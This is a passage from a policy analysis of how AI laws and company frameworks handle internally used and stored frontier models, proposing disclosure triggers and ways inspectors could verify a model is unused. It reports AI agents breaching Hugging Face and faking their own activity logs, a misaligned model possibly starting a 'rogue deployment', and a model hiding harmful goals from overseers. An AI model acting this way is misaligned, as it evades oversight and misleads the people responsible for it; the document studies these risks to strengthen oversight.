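In a January 2026 paper, Kwon and Casper compare the EU's rules with SB 53, the RAISE Act and the federal Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which is still a bill. They find three gaps in how these measures treat internal use: unclear scope, fixed reporting dates for systems that keep changing, and regulators' lack of information.

"Extensively" and the EU's treatment of staff use are both examples of unclear scope. The federal bill would require developers of the most advanced systems to hand over code, training data and weights on request, even if they never deployed anything. But the penalty Kwon and Casper identify for not complying is a ban on deploying the system, which would not affect a company that already planned to keep its model internal.

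Fixed reporting dates suit products released in versions, which customers want to stay the same for a while. But staff can retrain an internal model every day, give it new tools, or split it into several variants. Kwon and Casper imagine a system that its developer assesses in January and changes daily throughout February. By March it may be much more capable, although no single change was large enough to report under the company's own criteria. The whole period in which a model is used only internally can also fall between reports. Anthropic's staff used Claude Mythos Preview for six weeks before its public announcement, about half the interval between quarterly summaries.

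The hardest gap to close is that a regulator can't ask about a model it doesn't know exists, and the developer may be the only source of that information for an internal model. New York's disclosure statements identify the companies but not their models. Whistleblowers can help in California, where SB 53 protects employees responsible for dealing with the risk of critical safety incidents and requires large developers to give them an anonymous way to raise concerns. New York's RAISE Act has no equivalent provisions.

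Hugging Face noticed the breach without OpenAI's help, but only because the agents attacked a company with its own security team. If the agents had stayed inside OpenAI's systems, outsiders would have had nothing to notice. Illinois's annual audits, which the legislature adopted after Kwon and Casper wrote, may help from 2028.

One remedy in the paper is to base duties on what a model does, such as whether the company relies on it or gives it access to sensitive systems. Another is to apply duties once a developer has used a set total amount of computing to run a model. Kwon and Casper admit that regulators would struggle to verify what a model does, and that a computing limit would be easier to check but might catch harmless uses and miss dangerous ones. A computing limit still looks like the better starting point, because developers could not avoid it by calling their work research.

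### A proposed standard for risk reports

The state laws leave developers to decide what an internal-use report should contain. In April 2026 Delaney and colleagues proposed a common standard for reports under SB 53, the RAISE Act and the EU's Code of Practice. A developer would work through it as follows:

1. It asks whether the internal system is riskier than anything it has released. This could be because the system is more capable, has fewer safeguards, or comes from a new kind of training that makes bad goals harder to rule out. If not, the standard asks for nothing more than existing law does.
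2. It asks whether anything has undermined its previous safety case, or whether it has never written one. If so, it sends the regulator a new or updated case within 14 days.
3. Otherwise, it sends a report once three months have passed since the last. If little has changed, most of the report can repeat the old one.

The report deals separately with a model that misbehaves on its own and an employee who misuses the model. For each, the developer considers means, motive and opportunity. Means are the abilities needed to do harm undetected. Evidence of these includes hacking tests and the share of the company's real engineering tasks that the model can complete. Evidence about a model's motive includes "honeypot" tests, which give the model what looks like an unwatched chance to act against its developer. Opportunity depends on permissions and monitoring.

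Delaney and colleagues expect that safety arguments based on a model lacking the means to cause harm will weaken as models improve. They also want developers to give the strongest objections to their own conclusions and to explain any evidence they leave out. These are good requirements, because a regulator reading a summary cannot otherwise tell whether an omission was considered or careless.

Internal Model 1 would almost certainly have needed a report under this standard, because OpenAI described it as more capable than GPT-5.6 Sol and was running it with reduced safeguards. The standard also calls for a new safety case after a serious, unforeseen incident. If OpenAI had treated the internet access in late May as such an incident, the regulator would have had a report by about 9 June. But the standard relies on the developer to recognise that something important has happened, and at OpenAI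 the people who saw the early signs were not the ones who could act on them.

The test of acceptable risk is also rather lenient. A developer has to argue that internal use adds no meaningful risk beyond what publicly available AI systems already pose, which becomes easier to argue as public models become more dangerous.

### Four categories of disclosure

Also in April, Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, proposed a list of questions for developers to answer. It applies to any model doing "privileged tasks", meaning work that shapes the developer's research or core systems, whether or not customers can also use the model. The questions fall into four categories:

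- **Capabilities:** how the model differs from public ones, and how much of the company's internal inference it accounts for.
- **Usage:** what the model does, how long it works without human direction, and what proportion of changes to the training process a human expert reviews.
- **Safety mitigations:** how the company monitors the model, and whether it has tried to defeat its own safeguards.
- **Governance:** which uses the company bans, who has access, and how it plans to respond to worrying behaviour.

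Developers would report every 90 days, or sooner after a significant change, with a general account for the public and a fuller one for regulators or trusted outside assessors. For a company unwilling to answer everything, Charnock and colleagues prioritise four items: the behaviours it watches for and its planned responses, the gap between its internal and public models, its safeguards, and human review of changes to training. The last is a particularly good choice because it is a single number that reveals little sensitive information. A regulator who saw it fall from 90% to 10% would learn a great deal about how far AI had taken over the work.

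The most obvious drawback of disclosure is that it can expose trade secrets. Figures on computing could reveal a company's research strategy or a training run that competitors don't know about, and could make those competitors speed up. Charnock and colleagues reply that developers can publish broad or adjusted figures, wait a little before naming related models, and give sensitive details only to people bound by confidentiality agreements. Anthropic has already published an estimate that Mythos Preview made its staff four times as productive on average, so companies can evidently disclose some of this information without disastrous results.

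Security is a more serious concern, because a detailed account of how a company monitors its models would help anyone trying to get around the monitoring. Charnock and colleagues would let developers describe their general training methods in public but keep the details of particular safeguards for regulators and trusted assessors. Delaney and colleagues would put everything about insider threats in a separate confidential annex. They also suggest that companies consider whether a misbehaving AI system might read the report when they decide what to redact.

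Confidentiality is less helpful to a company that fears embarrassment. It limits the public damage, but regulators may still dislike what they read, and a company that expects this may avoid examining its own practices too closely. Charnock and colleagues accept that they cannot remove this problem, but argue that finding weaknesses early is worth it.

They also concede that outsiders would find the reports hard to verify, but think developers have little incentive to mislead, partly because a written record could later expose them. That seems optimistic, because the record exposes a false statement only if someone eventually learns the truth, and a company may never release the model.

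### When the public sees only a model's work

An unreleased model's output can become public while the model stays inside the company. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 mathematics manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 problems. It withdrew three the next day over a sign error, as Retraction Watch reported in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts...* (2026). Mills also mentions a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that an Anthropic mathematician presented using an unreleased research version of Claude.

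Mathematicians can check a proof without knowing anything about the model that wrote it. About 45% of OpenAI's papers came with code that lets a computer check the proofs, according to the Xena Project's *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). But readers can learn little from the proofs about the model's other abilities, its safeguards, or who in the company uses it and for what. Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026) reports that the model received about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each. Without that figure, readers would not have known how many attempts had failed.

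Publishing a model's output is not deployment under SB 53, so the papers did not trigger a transparency report. The state may receive a summary of the risks from the model's internal use, but mathematicians reading the proofs will not. This is odd, because the papers revealed that OpenAI had an exceptionally strong model, so keeping its existence secret was no longer a reason to withhold a basic account of its risks. A developer that publishes a model's work could reasonably publish a page or two on the model's safeguards and internal uses at the same time.

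The rules are harder to apply when a company sells a model's output but keeps the model inside the company. Mills reports that some people want the strongest models to stay inside the leading companies, with outsiders benefiting through products for science, mathematics and business. If a customer types a question and software passes it to the model, the customer is using the model, and the developer has deployed it under California's SB 53. If the customer instead sends a problem to the developer's staff, who run the model and send back a solution, SB 53 would probably not require a transparency report, because the customer never has access to the model. The European Commission might well treat the same arrangement as placing the model on the market if the service reached EU customers, because the internal work would then be essential to a service for third parties.

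## Does a finished model kept in reserve count as deployed?

A reserve model is ready for release but is not in use. It does not count as deployed under any current US law, and few rules require its developer to disclose it. The main exception is the EU, which expects developers to notify it of very large models they intend to sell there.

### One model under each rule

Suppose a large Californian developer finishes a model in February 2027, after the New York and Illinois laws take effect. Training took 3 × 10^26 operations. The company has finished testing the model and stores the weights on its own servers. No employee uses the model for work and no customer has seen it, but the company could release it within a day. The company plans to sell the model worldwide, including in the EU, but has not chosen a release date.

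| Law or framework | Deployed? | What the developer owes now, and to whom | What it owes later, and when |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | No | Nothing about this model | A public transparency report, by the time a third party gets access |
| RAISE Act (New York) | No | A disclosure statement to the state about the company, not the model | The same report as in California |
| SB 315 (Illinois) | No | A similar statement about the company | The same report, partly machine-readable |
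| AB 2013 (California) | No | Nothing | Public documentation of training data, before public availability |
| FRONTIER Act (House bill) | No | Nothing about this model, unless the government issues an emergency order | A transparency report, at deployment |
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (Senate bill) | No | Code, training data and weights, if the Department of Energy asks | Federal testing, before deployment |
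| EU AI Act | Not on the market | Notice to the Commission, within two weeks of expecting to pass the threshold | A Model Report to the AI Office at market placement, if the company signed the Code of Practice |
| Interim Measures (China) | Not a public service | Nothing | Possibly a security assessment and a filing, for a public service |
| Executive Order 14409 (US) | No definition | Nothing; the developer may consult the government | Voluntary government access, for up to 30 days before partners receive it |
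| OpenAI's stages (November 2026) | No, still in research | Nothing to outsiders | An internal safety review, before staff use |
| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy 3.4 | Unclear | Possibly a place in the next public Risk Report | Further reports once the model is in use |
| Google DeepMind's framework | No | Nothing to outsiders | A safety case before launch, if the model reaches a critical level |
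| Meta's framework | No | Nothing to outsiders; only a core team has access if the risk is high | A risk decision, before release |
| Microsoft, Amazon and xAI | No | Nothing to outsiders | Safeguards before deployment, if the model exceeds their thresholds |

So the European Commission would know about the model, but might have little more than an estimate of its training compute, sent before training began. If the developer meant to keep the model out of the EU, the Commission would not expect even that estimate.

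SB 53 treats storage as a possible source of catastrophic risk, and a large developer must explain in its framework how it protects unreleased weights. Anthropic's *Voluntary Commitments* says the company's framework for complying with the law covers this. But a company can describe its security measures without revealing that it has a new model.

Anthropic's policy is the hardest to apply. The version in force until February 2026 would have covered this model because it set conditions for storing models. Anthropic now relies on Risk Reports. The August report discusses a heavily used model, but that doesn't settle whether an unused one would get an entry.

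### What if the model does some work?

If the developer loads the weights for one week and has the model write training data for another model, that is internal use but still not deployment under SB 53. If the company assesses the catastrophic risk of that week's work, the assessment belongs in its next quarterly summary to the state. OpenAI would still call the work research if it happened inside a sandbox. Anthropic's experimental 14-day wait would probably delay the work, because writing training data for a better model is capabilities research.

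The EU counts this computing towards the *new* model's total, so a notification to the Commission could include it in a single number without identifying the reserve model.

**Grading another model's answers** is legally similar but easier to overlook. If the grader has bad judgement, the model in training can learn it. An engineer can make the reserve model the grader by changing one line in a settings file, and it may then produce millions of scores that no employee reads. A company that counts a model as used only when staff type questions into it could say in good faith that nobody uses the reserve model.

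The Commission might also see this case differently from the first, because it asks whether internal work is essential to a product. A developer that could not have trained its commercial chatbot without the grader would struggle to argue that the grader is inessential, so the grader might count as being on the EU market even though it has no customers.

If the developer distils the reserve model into a released product, only the product is deployed. Any transparency report due under California's SB 53 would then describe the smaller model. The law's computing total does not clearly include the computing used to train a separate model that supplied the training examples, so the product could fall below 10^26 operations and need no report. Customers would still be getting some of the reserve model's ability through the product, so it seems wrong to call the reserve model unused without mentioning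 the product.

Finally, a developer might **show the model to one customer**. If an employee runs the model while the customer watches, this is probably not deployment under SB 53, because the customer has no access. If the customer can type questions, it probably is, because the main purpose of a sales trial is to make a sale, not to evaluate the model. A hands-on trial for a business in the EU, even a free one, would also place the model on the market there.

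### The undisclosed-models loophole

The US government took two steps in June 2026 to learn about powerful models and keep them from adversaries, but neither was designed for models that developers had not announced. The America First Policy Institute's *Under the Radar* calls this the "undisclosed-models loophole". The institute, a think tank close to the Trump administration, defines undisclosed models as newly trained models that only the company's staff know about and can use. It estimates that in early 2026 they were about two months ahead of public models.

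The institute mostly has in mind models that staff use heavily. The same gap exists for a reserve model if the developer doesn't disclose it, and outsiders are even less likely to notice it.

President Trump signed the first measure, Executive Order 14409, on 2 June. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), its text in the Federal Register, directs agencies to create a classified test of models' hacking abilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models score highly enough to be "covered frontier models". Developers can then choose to give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before its planned release "to other trusted partners". An earlier draft allowed up to 90 days, which some in the industry wanted to cut to 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order*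 (2026).

The 30-day period is counted back from a planned release, so it never starts if no release is planned. The order also lets developers ask the government whether models "under development" are covered, so some undisclosed models could be covered much earlier. But a developer might argue that a reserve model is neither under development, because it is finished, nor planned for release, because nobody has set a date. That reading would serve the developer's interests, but the order does not rule it out.

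The second measure was the export control of 12 June that led Anthropic to switch off Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter required a licence before any foreign person, anywhere in the world, could receive "the Mythos or Fable models", as quoted in News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The America First Policy Institute points out that a reportedly leaked copy names Mythos 5 and Fable 5 specifically and does not mention successors or equivalents. The control may therefore not cover a later Mythos, although the quoted phrase might seem broad enough to include one. The Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026) also treated the action as concerning "a single AI model".

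The Commerce Department had no general category to use instead. According to a Harvard Law Review essay, a Biden-era rule would have added model weights to the export control list, but the Trump administration rescinded it in May 2025. Such a category could have covered a successor model as soon as training ended, whatever it was called.

The institute mentions second-hand reports, which it doesn't identify, that a successor to Mythos finished training in late June and faced no controls. If the reports are right, Anthropic's foreign employees could have been barred from models the public had been using two weeks earlier but still free to use a stronger one. In August Anthropic disclosed Model 2, which was more capable than Mythos 5 and may or may not be the successor in those reports.

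The department began to relax the controls on 26 June. Its new letter also identified the model by name, as "the Claude Mythos 5 Model", and allowed access for listed organisations and Anthropic's foreign staff, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reported that the list included more than 100 US institutions.

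The institute warns that a company such as Safe Superintelligence, which has never released a model, may be invisible to the government, and that a foreign state that stole an undisclosed model would have better tools than the agencies defending against it. It also warns that an employee might misuse such a model, and its argument there relies heavily on nationality. It says that over half of the researchers at top companies are foreign nationals, and that unvetted Chinese nationals may make up as much as 50% of all researchers. Those figures would leave hardly any foreign researchers from countries other than China, so the second is probably too high. Vetting everyone who can load the weights would address the risk of employee misuse more directly.

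The institute offers three ways to close the gap:

1. The agencies could read the executive order's phrase "under development" to mean that developers should offer access as soon as a model matches or beats the best one otherwise available in the company. This would stay voluntary.
2. The President could require top companies to give agencies such as the NSA access at that point. The duty would include models that had not taken the classified test but would probably meet its threshold.
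3. The President could require or invite regular reports, perhaps monthly, on the abilities of each company's best undisclosed models, the computing they use and any security weaknesses.

All three would apply whether or not anyone used the model, so they could cover the February 2027 model. But comparing a model with the best one inside the company would exclude the reserve model if staff were already using something slightly stronger, even though the reserve model might be far better than anything the public or the government had.

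Requiring access would give the government the most, but the institute does not say which statute would let the President do this, and the order disclaims any authority for mandatory licensing or preclearance. For a model in storage, the third option, a monthly report, seems best. It would reveal that the model existed without requiring the company to send out a copy of the weights, which would also have to be guarded.

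### The unpublished review before release

The administration turned the executive order into a detailed framework by early August. It briefed a few companies on the framework at the White House on 4 August and told them it would not publish the document. Semafor's *White House's AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026) reports that some in the industry worry that companies left out of the briefing will not volunteer because they know too little about the framework. The framework was still unpublished in mid-October, when Conner (2026) asked in *The Many Open Questions* which models it covers.

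Public information about the framework comes mainly from people who attended or heard about the briefings. They told Axios (*Inside Trump's AI framework*, 2026) that it covers closed models with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks but does not clearly define either phrase. It excludes open models, whose weights anyone can download. Officials encouraged companies to submit versions as close to release as possible, which suits a reserve model with a launch date but gives the government little early warning about other models.

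Axios reported that during the review "employees would be limited from accessing models", the models would stay in high-security environments, and detailed logs would record who opened them. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*, took "employees" to mean the developer's own staff. If that is right, a frontier model under review would be close to a reserve model for up to 30 days, with the government's knowledge.

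The sentence could also refer to government employees. The executive order calls for safeguards against insider risk when agencies receive a model, and limiting officials' access would be a natural safeguard. Without the text, we cannot tell which reading is correct.

Limiting use by the developer's staff would make it harder to find problems that tests missed, because staff use often reveals them. The limits might also come too late to reduce the risk much, as employees could have used a near-final version for months before the company submitted it.

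Critics doubt that the review is voluntary. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the export controls on Anthropic were an implicit threat to every other developer. Two weeks after the letter, OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to a preview at the government's request, and held the broad launch until officials approved it in July. Holding up a launch puts pressure on a company that wants to sell its model, but not on one that is content to keep it in storage.

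The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticises the order for letting the NSA's director both set the standard for a covered model and decide which models meet it. It suggests that federally funded research centres, which have secure facilities and don't depend on developers for money, should check the assessments.

### OpenAI's early notice about Astra

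On the evening of 6 August 2026, two days after the White House briefing, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out Critical hacking abilities in Astra, a model it had not yet released. It announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). The company paused internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security rules, and said it would test the model with government agencies and selected safety organisations.

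OpenAI also chose to tell the government that it planned to hold Astra back, according to a White House official quoted in Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*. The official's statement doesn't show whether the government also received the test results or only the new timetable.

In its September update, OpenAI said it had delayed parts of Astra's development as well as its release. It held back a large reinforcement learning run for future versions until 28 August, and some smaller experimental runs for longer. Astra was not a reserve model, because OpenAI was still developing it and staff could continue any work that met the new rules.

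The case does show that a company can disclose an unreleased model quickly, including its name and most dangerous ability, without publishing the details of an attack. But Astra was an upcoming product, so OpenAI was going to announce it soon anyway, and a warning that a model is extraordinarily powerful is also a kind of advertisement. A company has much less reason to volunteer the same facts about a model it may never sell. OpenAI said nothing publicly about the internal model that caused most of the damage at Hugging Face until after the break-in.

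### Triggers other than deployment

A law could start a duty to disclose at some point other than deployment. The obvious candidates treat the February 2027 model quite differently.

| Trigger | When the duty begins | Does it cover the reserve model? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Before or during training | Yes | A poor measure of ability |
| Capability | When the model reaches a set score | Yes, if somebody tests it | Depends on honest and thorough tests |
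| Readiness for release | When little work remains before launch | Yes | Easy to avoid by leaving a step undone |
| Importance to investors | When the company sells shares or reports to shareholders | Only if the model affects the company's value | Concerns money rather than safety |

The United States has tried the first of these. President Biden's Executive Order 14110, signed in October 2023, required companies to report to the government if they were developing, or planned to develop, a general model trained with more than 10^26 operations. They had to describe their training plans, security, and safety tests, and say who owned and held the weights. The requirement about weights suited reserve models unusually well because it applied whether or not anyone was running the model.

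In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule that would have made the reports quarterly and included training runs planned for the following six months. The rule never became final. The Trump administration revoked the Biden order on its first day in office, according to Lewis Brisbois' *New Executive Order Sets Voluntary Framework for AI Oversight and Cybersecurity*. The Center for American Progress considers that order's requirements minor compared with the present system. That is a fair comparison of government power over releases, but officials would have learned more under the Biden order about a model with no release date.

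Developers can estimate a model's training compute in advance, as they must for notification under Article 52 of the EU AI Act. But this figure doesn't indicate when a model is finished, and a small model distilled from a large one may be more dangerous than its training compute suggests.

A **capability** trigger, like the one in Executive Order 14409, is closer to what governments worry about. The threshold can also rise as ordinary models improve, so a reserve model that was alarming in February might not need a report by the autumn. But a score depends on how hard the tester tries, and a developer that tests without the right tools or stops early may get a low one. It could also delay the test, which is why the America First Policy Institute would include models that would likely qualify if tested.

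No law yet uses **readiness for release** as its trigger, though it describes a reserve model better than the other triggers do. A company could avoid such a trigger by finishing everything except the last signature on its system card and saying that the model was not ready. A time limit would help. For example, a developer might have to report any large model 60 days after the last major training step, even if other release work remained. The law would still have to define which training steps count as major.

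### Would investors have to know?

Under US securities law, a fact is "material" if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important. A company doesn't have to publish every material fact immediately, but it must disclose what the official forms require and any facts investors need to avoid being misled. The general test doesn't require a company to list its trained models, but a company that told investors it had no stronger model ready while holding one in reserve could be in serious trouble.

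Anthropic's share sale makes this a practical question. The company has applied to list its shares on Nasdaq and filed *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) on 2 November. According to the filing, Anthropic must, as a public benefit corporation, balance shareholders' financial interests against other people's interests and its public mission. This gives it a lawful reason to hold back a profitable model, so investors may well ask how often it might do so. The original filing devoted 90 pages to risk, according to ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026).

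Unreleased models also matter to Anthropic's business plan. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reads the core plan as "closing the loop", in which AI builds better AI, and reports that Anthropic believes it will lose to its rivals if it fails to do this. A model that only staff use could therefore be worth more to shareholders than one on sale. Holding a model back might also help the company's reputation. *What Anthropic's too-dangerous-to-release AI model means for its upcoming IPO* (Nolan, 2026) calls the decision to hold back Mythos unusual for a company preparing to sell shares, but says it could pay off in the long run.

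Materiality would still be a poor safety rule. A strong reserve model could greatly change the value of a company with one product but barely affect the value of a much larger company such as Alphabet, Google's parent, even though theft of the model would be equally dangerous in both cases. Investors may also care more about when a model will earn money than about how well it is guarded.

### The case for disclosing reserve models

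Outsiders need time to prepare for a powerful model. Project Glasswing gave some companies weeks to repair their software before Anthropic released a comparable model to everyone. SB 53 would let the developer in the February example wait through those weeks and publish its transparency report only when it releases the model. If the developer confidentially notified a government agency while the model was in storage, defenders could start preparing earlier.

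Theft is the main danger while the model is in storage. A thief could run the model without the developer's monitoring, and the state laws might not require the developer to report the theft unless it caused actual harm. Disclosing the model would not secure the file, and a public announcement might attract thieves. A confidential notice to the government would be less likely to do so, and the government might then be able to warn the developer about an attack it knew of.

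Rules that begin at deployment can also give developers a reason to delay release. A developer has almost no obligations under these rules until it releases the model, when it has to publish a report and face questions about it. Companies lose revenue by waiting, so few would do it only to avoid writing a report. The incentive to wait is stronger when release might bring an export control or a government review.

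In *Beware delaying public deployment*, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, argues more broadly against delay. It describes developers using an AI system internally to build a more capable successor. If the first system has harmful goals, it may pass them on, and a safety check before the successor's public release would then come too late. The successor might hide its goals, or be so useful that its developer releases it anyway. Meanwhile, the public, outside researchers and most of the government would not understand how far AI had advanced.

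The essay therefore recommends against delaying public release unless developers also slow development and internal use. It suggests that when a model is close to automating AI research, it might be best to release it before using it for that research. It acknowledges that criminals could use a released model and that competitors could use it to speed up their own research, which it describes as plausibly the biggest drawback. It concludes that delay probably reduces misuse in the short term but is more likely to be harmful over longer periods, and it describes this conclusion as far from certain.

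The argument is weaker for a true reserve model, because the company's staff are not using it to get ahead of everyone else. Delay still keeps a useful model from the public, and the company can continue developing the next one. If staff quietly start using the model, the essay's concern applies in full. This favours a duty that depends on capability and applies equally to released, internal and stored models, since a developer could not avoid it by waiting.

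### The case against

A model that nobody runs cannot hack a company or give bad medical advice. Regulators have limited time and should spend most of it on the models that thousands of people or agents are using. They therefore have good reason to ask for less information about a reserve model, but they should not ignore it, because its status can change within a day and outsiders may see no sign of the change. A brief notice when the model goes into storage and another when it comes out would take little of a regulator's time.

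Secrecy is a better objection, as it is for models in internal use. Confidential reports reduce the problem but don't remove it, because agencies can leak or be broken into. A report could omit the training method and still give the model's general level of ability, the date training ended, where the weights are and who can load them. The last two are sensitive enough that a company might reasonably insist on showing them to officials in person.

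The amount of paperwork also depends on which models must be reported. Suppose a developer carries out ten large training runs a year and saves 200 versions from each. Reporting every version would mean 2,000 reports a year, nearly all of them useless. Reporting once per run would mean ten. If the duty covered only finished models that were clearly stronger than the developer's best released one, there might be three or four.

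Anthropic's description of Model 2 shows why the limit should not depend on the company's plans. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports Anthropic as saying that it trains "many different exploratory versions" it does not intend to release, including Model 2. That supports the complaint about paperwork. But staff used Model 2 heavily, so exempting exploratory versions would have exempted one of the company's most capable models.

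## Which records and inspectors could show that a model is not in use?

Suppose the developer with the reserve model of February 2027 tells a regulator at the end of August that the model is not in use. The regulator could check this only if the claim were more exact, for example that no copy of the weights, and no model derived from them, was used for any work between 1 March and 31 August.

"Copy" has to include backups, compressed versions, copies on rented servers and copies loaded onto chips. "Derived" has to include models made by further training or by distillation. "Work" should mean everything except an agreed list of tests, so grading another model's answers counts as work even if no employee reads the scores. If the developer distilled the model into a product in February, it should name the product.

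To prove that a model is not in use, an inspector must rule out use of every copy on every day of the period, whereas one good example, such as a record of a single job, is enough to prove that it is in use. The inspector also has to know that the list of copies is complete, and the developer wrote the list. If the weights fill two terabytes, an ordinary data-centre link of 10 gigabits per second can copy them in about 27 minutes without changing the original file.

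The developer could also be honestly mistaken. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) warns that a misaligned model might start a "rogue deployment" inside an AI company, in which it runs without permission. An executive who didn't know about this would sincerely deny that the model was in use.

Still, the claim that a model is not in use is more clear-cut than most claims AI companies make. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, complains that companies don't make structured claims about risk that outsiders can verify or falsify. There is no settled test for whether a model is safe, but whether it was used in June, for example, has a definite answer, even if that answer is hard to get.

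### What the company's records can establish

An inspector would probably start with an inventory of the company's models, including saved versions, derived models, the location of every copy and the people who can load it. The inspector can test this inventory, since finding one copy on an unlisted server would show that it is wrong, but the inventory alone cannot show that it is complete. For example, a research team might fine-tune a copy for an experiment and forget to register the result. Budgets and chip reservations would help an inspector find a missing frontier model, because large training runs are expensive, but they would help much less with a small distilled one.

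Access logs record which accounts opened or copied a file. A complete log can show that nobody fetched the weights from a particular store. However, a server can load a model in February and run it for months without opening the file again, so an empty log for June is consistent with heavy use that month. Someone with enough permissions, or an AI agent, may also be able to edit the log. In the Hugging Face breach, agents faked parts of their own activity logs. Sending each entry immediately to a second system that the developer's staff cannot change would help.

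Job records are better evidence. They show which program ran on which chips, for how long and for whom. Their main weakness is that engineers can mislabel jobs, for example by calling a job "evaluation" when it is grading answers for a training run. The inspector therefore has to check the settings to see which weights the job loaded.

Nobody could do that for every job at a large developer. Checking a random sample would reveal routine use but probably miss occasional use. Suppose the developer ran 50,000 jobs during the period and the inspector examined 500 at random. If the reserve model was used in 500 jobs, the sample would include at least one of them more than 99% of the time. If it was used in only ten, the sample would miss all ten about 90% of the time, even though ten jobs can produce a lot of training data.

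Companies also delete records. One developer told the Future of Life Institute that it keeps logs of inputs and outputs for at least 30 days. If it deletes them after 30 days, an inspector who arrives in August could not use them to check whether a model was in use in March.

### Interviews, signed statements and whistleblowers

Interviews can reveal uses that no record describes properly. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, says that employees help outside researchers find their blind spots, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Executives may not hear what their teams have seen, as happened at OpenAI before the Hugging Face breach, so the inspector should also talk to the people who set up training jobs. But even a truthful engineer may not know which model is scoring the answers in someone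 else's experiment.

A signed statement makes one person answerable for the claim. It is only as reliable as the search behind it, so it should name the model, the dates, the permitted tests and the records that the signatory checked. Otherwise an executive could sign in good faith without asking anyone. SB 53's ban on false statements about catastrophic risk might not cover a bare statement that a model is idle, and the maximum penalty of $1 million per violation is tiny for these companies. OpenAI, for example, was reportedly raising money at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

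Whistleblowers can contradict a false statement, but SB 53 protects rather few of them. Kwon and Casper explain that it covers employees "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". These employees may go to the attorney general or a federal authority if they reasonably believe that the developer has broken the act or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger from catastrophic risk. If they use a large developer's anonymous internal channel instead, the developer must give them monthly updates on its investigation.

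The people most likely to notice a reserve model in use are the engineers who run training jobs, but many of them have no responsibility for safety incidents, so the act's whistleblower protections don't cover them. The protections don't cover contractors either, some of whom are paid to rate models' answers. Even a covered employee might not be protected for reporting that a model was secretly in use, since such use doesn't necessarily break the act or endanger anyone. California's general whistleblower law protects other employees who report suspected violations of law, but that doesn't help much if using the model was legal.

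Company policies can go further. OpenAI opened a 24-hour line for anonymous reports in April 2024, and its policy recognises employees' right to report to government agencies, including the Securities and Exchange Commission and California's attorney general. Someone still has to recognise the problem and risk their career by reporting it. One job record from a whistleblower could prove that a model was in use. If nobody comes forward, the most likely explanation may be that the few people who know see nothing wrong.

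### Embedded evaluators at Anthropic

An embedded evaluator is an outside assessor who works inside a developer with access close to an employee's. In September 2026, Amodei committed Anthropic to having a team of them. According to the passage quoted in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026), such a team checks that the company keeps its safety promises, reports any incidents, and examines both the training process and the finished models. Checking a promise to leave a model idle would fit that role well.

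Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) announced that METR had started work on these terms. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and Accenture as evaluators and has held early talks with Hugging Face. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR employees have desks and company equipment at Anthropic, and can use internal tools with access similar to that of its risk assessment teams.

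Letting inspectors search for themselves is much better than having them read documents that the company chose. But a company's risk teams may not see everything that runs on its chips. If Anthropic's risk teams don't, METR's staff may not either, and would then need wider access to check that a model was idle.

METR can also publish more than before. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* under older terms, relying solely on the company's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review, though it made no redactions. Under the new arrangement, Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings, but it can require redactions within categories set in advance, and it decides what falls into them.

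In METR's first big assessment since then, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators could freely publish their highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing information that could speed up other developers. METR was allowed to disclose the redactions, and it included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

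If METR investigated a reserve model, it could presumably publish a finding such as "we found no use between March and August". Anthropic might well treat the job records that support it as confidential. The public would then have to trust METR's judgement, which is much better than trusting the company's.

Gyges doubts that METR can be a real check, arguing that it has too few staff, lacks independence, and has no authority that Anthropic cannot revoke. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of them. An accountant with such ties might have to withdraw from an audit. METR also acknowledges on its website that the companies it assesses have given it access to models and tokens (in effect, usage credits) for its research.

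Gyges wrote a month before Anthropic published the new terms. Given those terms, the suggestion that the plan looks like an attempt to evade oversight seems unfair, but the point about authority still stands because no law obliges Anthropic to keep METR in its offices. Sending the evaluators home would attract attention, which gives the company some reason to keep them, but a company secretly using a reserve model would also have a strong reason to send them away.

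A legal right of entry would fix this. Amodei now lists embedded evaluators as one of five elements that AI safety legislation should have, and Anthropic aims to propose by 15 December 2026 how governments could support the evaluators' funding, access and independence.

### OpenAI's narrower pilot

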